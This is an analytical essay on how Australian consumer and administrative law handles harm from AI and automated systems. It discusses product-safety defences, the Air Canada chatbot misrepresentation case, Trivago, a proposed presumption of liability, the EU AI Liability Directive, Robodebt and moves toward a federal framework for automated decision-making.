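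The Law Council of Australia's November 2024 submission mentions negligence only once, in a passage about unfair contracts. If the owner had to accept standard terms that excluded liability for negligence before she could use the robot, section 23 of the ACL might make the exclusion void. Partly because the Treasury had asked only about the ACL, the submission does not discuss how much testing a careful developer should do, or whether the developer of a general-purpose model owes a duty to people it will never meet. But the owner would have to rely on negligence if the manufacturers' defence succeeded.

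### Practical barriers

Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. The Law Council of Australia listed several obstacles:

- The ACL can apply to overseas businesses, but in practice it is difficult to get a repair, replacement or refund from one.
- Businesses increasingly use chatbots to deal with customers, and customers find it hard to retrieve a record of what the business told them.
- State and territory tribunals have backlogs, hear every kind of dispute and may require people to ask permission before they bring a lawyer.
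- Expert evidence is expensive. People with defective cars already need it to have any chance of success, and many cannot afford it.

An expert in robotics might easily cost more than the robot. The owner would be foolish to hire one to get a $4,000 refund, but she might do so if she were claiming for a broken wrist and months of lost wages. The Law Council also suggested that regulators may find AI easier to examine than human decisions because they can inspect the code. That may be true for the ACCC, but it does little to help an owner who has no power to inspect the code herself.

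The Treasury cited a 2023 survey in which 31% of consumers who had recently had a problem and acted on it had not yet resolved it. The survey covered all consumer problems, and AI is unlikely to make them easier to resolve. The Treasury expected that planned penalties for businesses that ignore the guarantees would help. It also noted that claimants no longer need the Federal Court's permission to serve documents overseas. This makes it easier to start a case against the American company, but not to collect any money the court awards.

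The consumer law committee of the Law Council's Legal Practice Section wanted government to consider a specialist ombudsman, like the one that handles complaints about banks and insurers. CHOICE and five other consumer groups (2024) made a similar proposal to the Treasury. Their scheme would cover digital products and services and could require businesses to hand over information about a complaint. That would probably help most consumers more than any change to the definitions, because it would give them evidence without a lawsuit.

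### Whether to amend the ACL

Some members of the Law Council of Australia thought the ACL was already proving unsuited to the risks of AI and would not cope in future without amendment. Others pointed out that it and its predecessors had dealt with complicated technology for decades. The Business Law Section's Competition and Consumer Committee took this second view, and argued that people who find the ACL hard to apply to AI mainly need education. The submission cited court decisions about misleading algorithms, such as the ACCC's case against the hotel booking site Trivago, which ended in penalties of $44.7 million.

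The Trivago case is good evidence that courts can deal with software that misleads people, but weak evidence about software that injures them. Education would help an owner who didn't know she could go back to the shop, but it would not help her overcome a defence under section 142.

The Law Council itself argued that Parliament should amend the ACL only if there are demonstrated harms that the ACL and other relevant Australian laws cannot address. It advised against quickly copying new and largely untested ideas from overseas. This sensibly avoids legislating for problems that never arise, but it is a demanding test. If "demonstrated" means that someone has to be injured, sue and lose, Parliament could wait a long time, since many people settle or never sue. A gap that lawyers can find by reading the statute should count. Negligence law arguably addresses the robot owner's injury already,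 but she would recover nothing under it if the company was careful.

The consumer groups assumed instead that the ACL has known gaps that government should close before people are hurt. They asked for a general duty to supply only safe products, across the whole AI supply chain, and for new consumer guarantees about software and updates. They also supported an EU proposal to presume causation in some AI cases, which the Law Council opposed. In a CHOICE survey of 1,058 households, 78% agreed that businesses should have to ensure that an AI system is fair and safe before releasing it. The survey shows that this idea is popular, but it does not show that existing law fails to achieve it.

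The Treasury's view was closer to that of the Competition and Consumer Committee. It found the ACL "generally well adapted" to AI and wanted better educational materials, along with the targeted changes to the definitions and the time-of-supply defence. It also found that Australian consumers have protections similar to those in the EU, and in some cases better ones. That is fair for refunds, since Australian guarantees can last longer than the two years EU law generally allows. Once the new EU directive applies, it will be much less convincing for someone injured by a robot after an update.

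The case for amending section 142 is the strongest. The Law Council raised the concern, the Treasury accepted it, and Nguyen and the EU arrived at much the same solution. But the Treasury did not draft an amendment, and left further consideration of AI and the ACL to the federal, state and territory consumer affairs ministers.

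## An automated decision or statement that harms someone

Software can also harm people by giving them false information or making decisions about them. The resulting loss is usually financial, and the rules on safety defects don't help. The best-known case involves a Canadian airline's chatbot.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still would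 not pay.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave wrong information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares listed in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers used, so the award was slightly too low.)

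The Law Council of Australia cited this case when it told the Treasury that businesses remain responsible for the AI they use. The decision supports a narrower rule, since the tribunal found Air Canada liable for being careless. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and a company with good test records might have shown that it took reasonable care. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so the case does not settle whether a business can exclude this kind of liability by contract. Australian courts do not have to follow the decision. In an email to other legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, was more positive and saw it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

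Australian law supports the Law Council's broader rule better than the Canadian case does. Under section 18 of the ACL, an Australian in Moffatt's position would not have to prove that the airline was careless. The main practical difficulty would be proving what the chatbot had said, though Moffatt had kept a screenshot.

The ACCC's case against Trivago shows how section 18 applies to an algorithm. Trivago advertised that its website helped people find the cheapest rate for a hotel room. But its ranking algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago per click, and often put a more expensive offer at the top. The Federal Court found in 2020 that Trivago had misled consumers, and imposed the $44.7 million penalty in April 2022. The Law Council also cited cases against Uber and the comparison site iSelect.

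Trivago had chosen what its algorithm would favour, so it had little basis for blaming the software. A company's intentions are not part of the test under section 18, so it should not matter that nobody at the company chooses the words when a chatbot invents a refund policy. It matters more to claimants that a regulator with lawyers and expert witnesses brought the Trivago case, and that the penalty went to the government. A traveller who had overpaid by $40 would have needed a separate claim to get the money back.

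### The presumption that the Law Council supports

Decisions are harder to challenge than false statements, because a business can usually refuse someone a loan or a job without breaking any law. The person has to find a legal rule that the decision broke and an organisation that is liable for it. In its 2021 report on human rights and technology, the Australian Human Rights Commission tried to make it easier to hold the organisation responsible. In Recommendation 11, it proposed legislation that would presume a company or other legal person responsible for making a decision to be "legally liable for the decision regardless of how it is made". The presumption would be rebuttable, so a court would accept it unless the decision-maker proved otherwise.

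Mondaq's *Unpacking the Australian Human Rights Commission's recommendations for AI regulation* takes this to mean that using AI does not change a decision-maker's liability. A lawful refusal of a loan would remain lawful, and a lender could not escape liability for an unlawful one by blaming its software. This is more sensible than the literal reading, which would make a lender liable for every loan it refused and cannot be what the Commission meant. The Commission's wording does not explain what would rebut the presumption, though proof that a hacker had altered the result might be enough.

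The Law Council's support dates from April 2020, almost a year before the Commission published Recommendation 11. The Commission was then consulting on an earlier version, which NSW Young Lawyers' *Submission on the Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper* (2020) also supported. In that version, the presumption applied to whoever "deploys an AI-informed decision-making system". The final wording is better for applicants if a lender buys credit scores from a company that runs the scoring software. Either of them might be said to deploy the system, but the lender makes the decision and is the one the applicant knows about.

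In November 2024 the Law Council of Australia told the Treasury that it had previously supported the proposal, and that the proposal could make claims easier where AI makes liability hard to prove. It repeated its condition that people must also have a clear and cost-effective way to seek compensation or a review of the decision. Cost mattered in the Air Canada case, where Moffatt had no lawyer, paid C$125 in fees and won without a hearing. The claim would not have been worth bringing in a court where it cost thousands of dollars to argue.

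### One refused loan under two rules

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a different presumption in its AI Liability Directive, which would have applied to fault-based claims outside contract. Under this "presumption of causality", a court would sometimes have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output.

Suppose a nurse applies for a $30,000 car loan at 8% interest. The lender's software refuses the application because it marks down people with gaps in their employment, and the nurse took a year of parental leave. She borrows the money elsewhere at 11%, which costs her about $2,600 more over five years. She might claim that the lender indirectly discriminated against women, who take more parental leave than men. Suppose also that the lender had a legal duty to check its software for bias and never did so. The two rules would help her with different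 parts of her case:

| What is in dispute | Recommendation 11 | The EU proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the lender answers for a decision made by software | The court presumes it | No general presumption; she must show that the lender was at fault |
| Whether the lender broke the law | She must prove it | She must prove it, unless the lender withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose |
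| Whether the breach led to the refusal | She must prove it | The court presumes it if the breach is reasonably likely to have influenced the output |
| Whether the refusal cost her money | She must prove it | She must prove it |

Recommendation 11 would not help her much, because the lender sent the refusal and could hardly deny that the decision was its own. Her main difficulty is showing that the software refused her because of the gap in her employment rather than for another reason, such as her credit card debt. The EU rule would have made the lender prove that it would have refused her anyway. But a court would not have applied this presumption to a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, if the lender showed that she could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself.

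The Law Council did not support the EU principle "at this time", saying it was "materially different" from Recommendation 11. That is true, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the EU rule. One argument against the rule is that, if a model is opaque, the lender may be no more able than the nurse to explain the refusal, and might have to pay for a loss that its breach did not cause. Another is that Australian judges can already infer a cause from the circumstances. But the lender chose the software and holds the records, and the presumption would have applied only after the nurse had established a breach. The EU rule would have been more useful to someone in the nurse's position than the one the Law Council supported.

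The Law Council of Australia's statements about these two proposals are hard to reconcile. In August 2023 it named the Directive as something to consider on liability. That did not commit it to supporting the Directive, so it was consistent in declining to do so a year later. Its November 2024 submission is harder to explain. There the Law Council included Recommendation 11 in a list of possible measures and said it had no preference among them. Perhaps it was maintaining its 2020 support for Recommendation 11 without ranking it against ideas it had not had time to discuss with its members. But rejecting the EU rule is itself a preference, so the disclaimer can't be quite right. The Law Council is best read as supporting Recommendation 11 in principle, on a condition, and wanting the government to examine it more closely.

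The European Commission announced in February 2025, less than three months after the submission, that it would withdraw the proposed Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal that October. The EU's new product liability directive would not help the nurse, because it does not cover purely financial losses like hers.

### When a government computer decides

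A government agency may be able to disown a computer's output more easily than Air Canada could. In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a man named Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him settle his tax debt, including interest, for a lump sum of about $839,000. He paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest. In 2018 a majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive it.

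Recommendation 11 might not have helped Pintarich, because the presumption applies to someone responsible for making a decision, and the court found that there was no decision. The Law Council cited the case in August 2023 and argued that humans must properly scrutinise automated conclusions so that those conclusions count as decisions. Legislation can also solve the problem directly. Federal social security law, for example, treats a decision made by an authorised computer program as the decision of the department's head. This goes further than Recommendation 11 because the department cannot rebut it.

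But the Robodebt scheme also operated in social security, so knowing who is responsible is not enough. Robodebt took people's yearly income from tax records and averaged it over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned $13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned $500 a fortnight while on benefits, and the scheme might demand money she did not owe. The scheme wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article by independent federal MP Kate Chaney on her website.

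The Law Council of Australia acknowledged in May 2024 that Robodebt was not an AI system, but thought it showed what happens when technology applies decisions blindly. The calculation was simple enough to check by hand. A limited release in July 2016 produced errors, but the government launched the scheme fully that September without a proper evaluation. People had restricted access to review while it operated. These failures could happen with any kind of software. A Senate committee noted in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* that automated decisions range from fixed formulas to machine learning. The Law Council later pointed to the British Post Office's Horizon software as another case in which a public institution trusted its technology too much and took more than two decades to put things right.

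The Law Council had made its most detailed demands a year before the Robodebt royal commission reported. In the Law Council of Australia's *Positioning Australia as a Leader in Digital Economy Regulation*, its June 2022 submission, it asked for an audit of all current and proposed automation in federal decisions, and for an assessment of each system before an agency used it. It also wanted legislation with several protections that would make it easier to hold an agency to account:

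- An Act would have to authorise automation expressly. If it did not, a person could argue that the agency had no power to let a computer decide.
- Agencies would notify people when automation played a significant part in a decision. Otherwise, someone might assume that an official had looked at the file and found a good reason.
- People could ask for reasons that a human can explain. With reasons, the student could have seen that the agency had averaged her income, and answered with her payslips.
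- A full audit trail would support the reasons, so that a court or tribunal could check how the system had reached the result and not just read an explanation written afterwards.
- People could have the decision reviewed, preferably by a human inside the agency, and the agency would have to tell them so. This is much cheaper than going to court.

Reasons are probably the hardest of these to provide when the system is an opaque machine-learning model. The Law Council's answer was for organisations to avoid systems whose decisions nobody can assess or test. That would rule out some accurate systems, but that loss seems justified when the decision affects whether someone can afford food.

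A reviewer can usually cancel or replace a bad decision, but cannot award damages for the harm it caused in the meantime. Robodebt's victims needed a class action to seek damages. They settled in 2020, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million after the royal commission had uncovered new evidence. Records therefore matter for compensation as well as for correcting mistakes.

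### Slow progress on a federal law

The royal commission recommended in July 2023 that the government consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted both recommendations in November, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on the framework from November 2024 to January 2025. The Law Council of Australia responded that a consistent framework was essential because agencies were relying more on automation, with little transparency and little guidance about when it was appropriate. It wanted the framework to be flexible, but its main requirement was that automated decisions be lawful, fair, rational and transparent.

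*Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the consultation from August 2025, shows that the department was still only considering a framework for federal agencies' use of automated decision-making (ADM). In July 2026, Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* that the government had made a framework a priority and put the Attorney-General in charge of it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes it as one of five AI safety priorities.

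Kate Chaney MP introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026 to set up a mandatory framework for automated decision-making, as her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) explains. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported that the bill would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across federal services, including aged care and disability support. These requirements are close to what the Law Council asked for in 2022. But the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said in September that consultations were continuing.

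Meanwhile, agencies are still drafting Acts that let computers make decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, asked agencies in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) to consider what happens when an official replaces a computer's decision with a new one, and whether the person affected can have the new decision reviewed on its merits. Under the new duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies, people may learn that an agency uses automation, but not that a computer decided their own case. The duty also gives them no right to have a human reconsider the decision.
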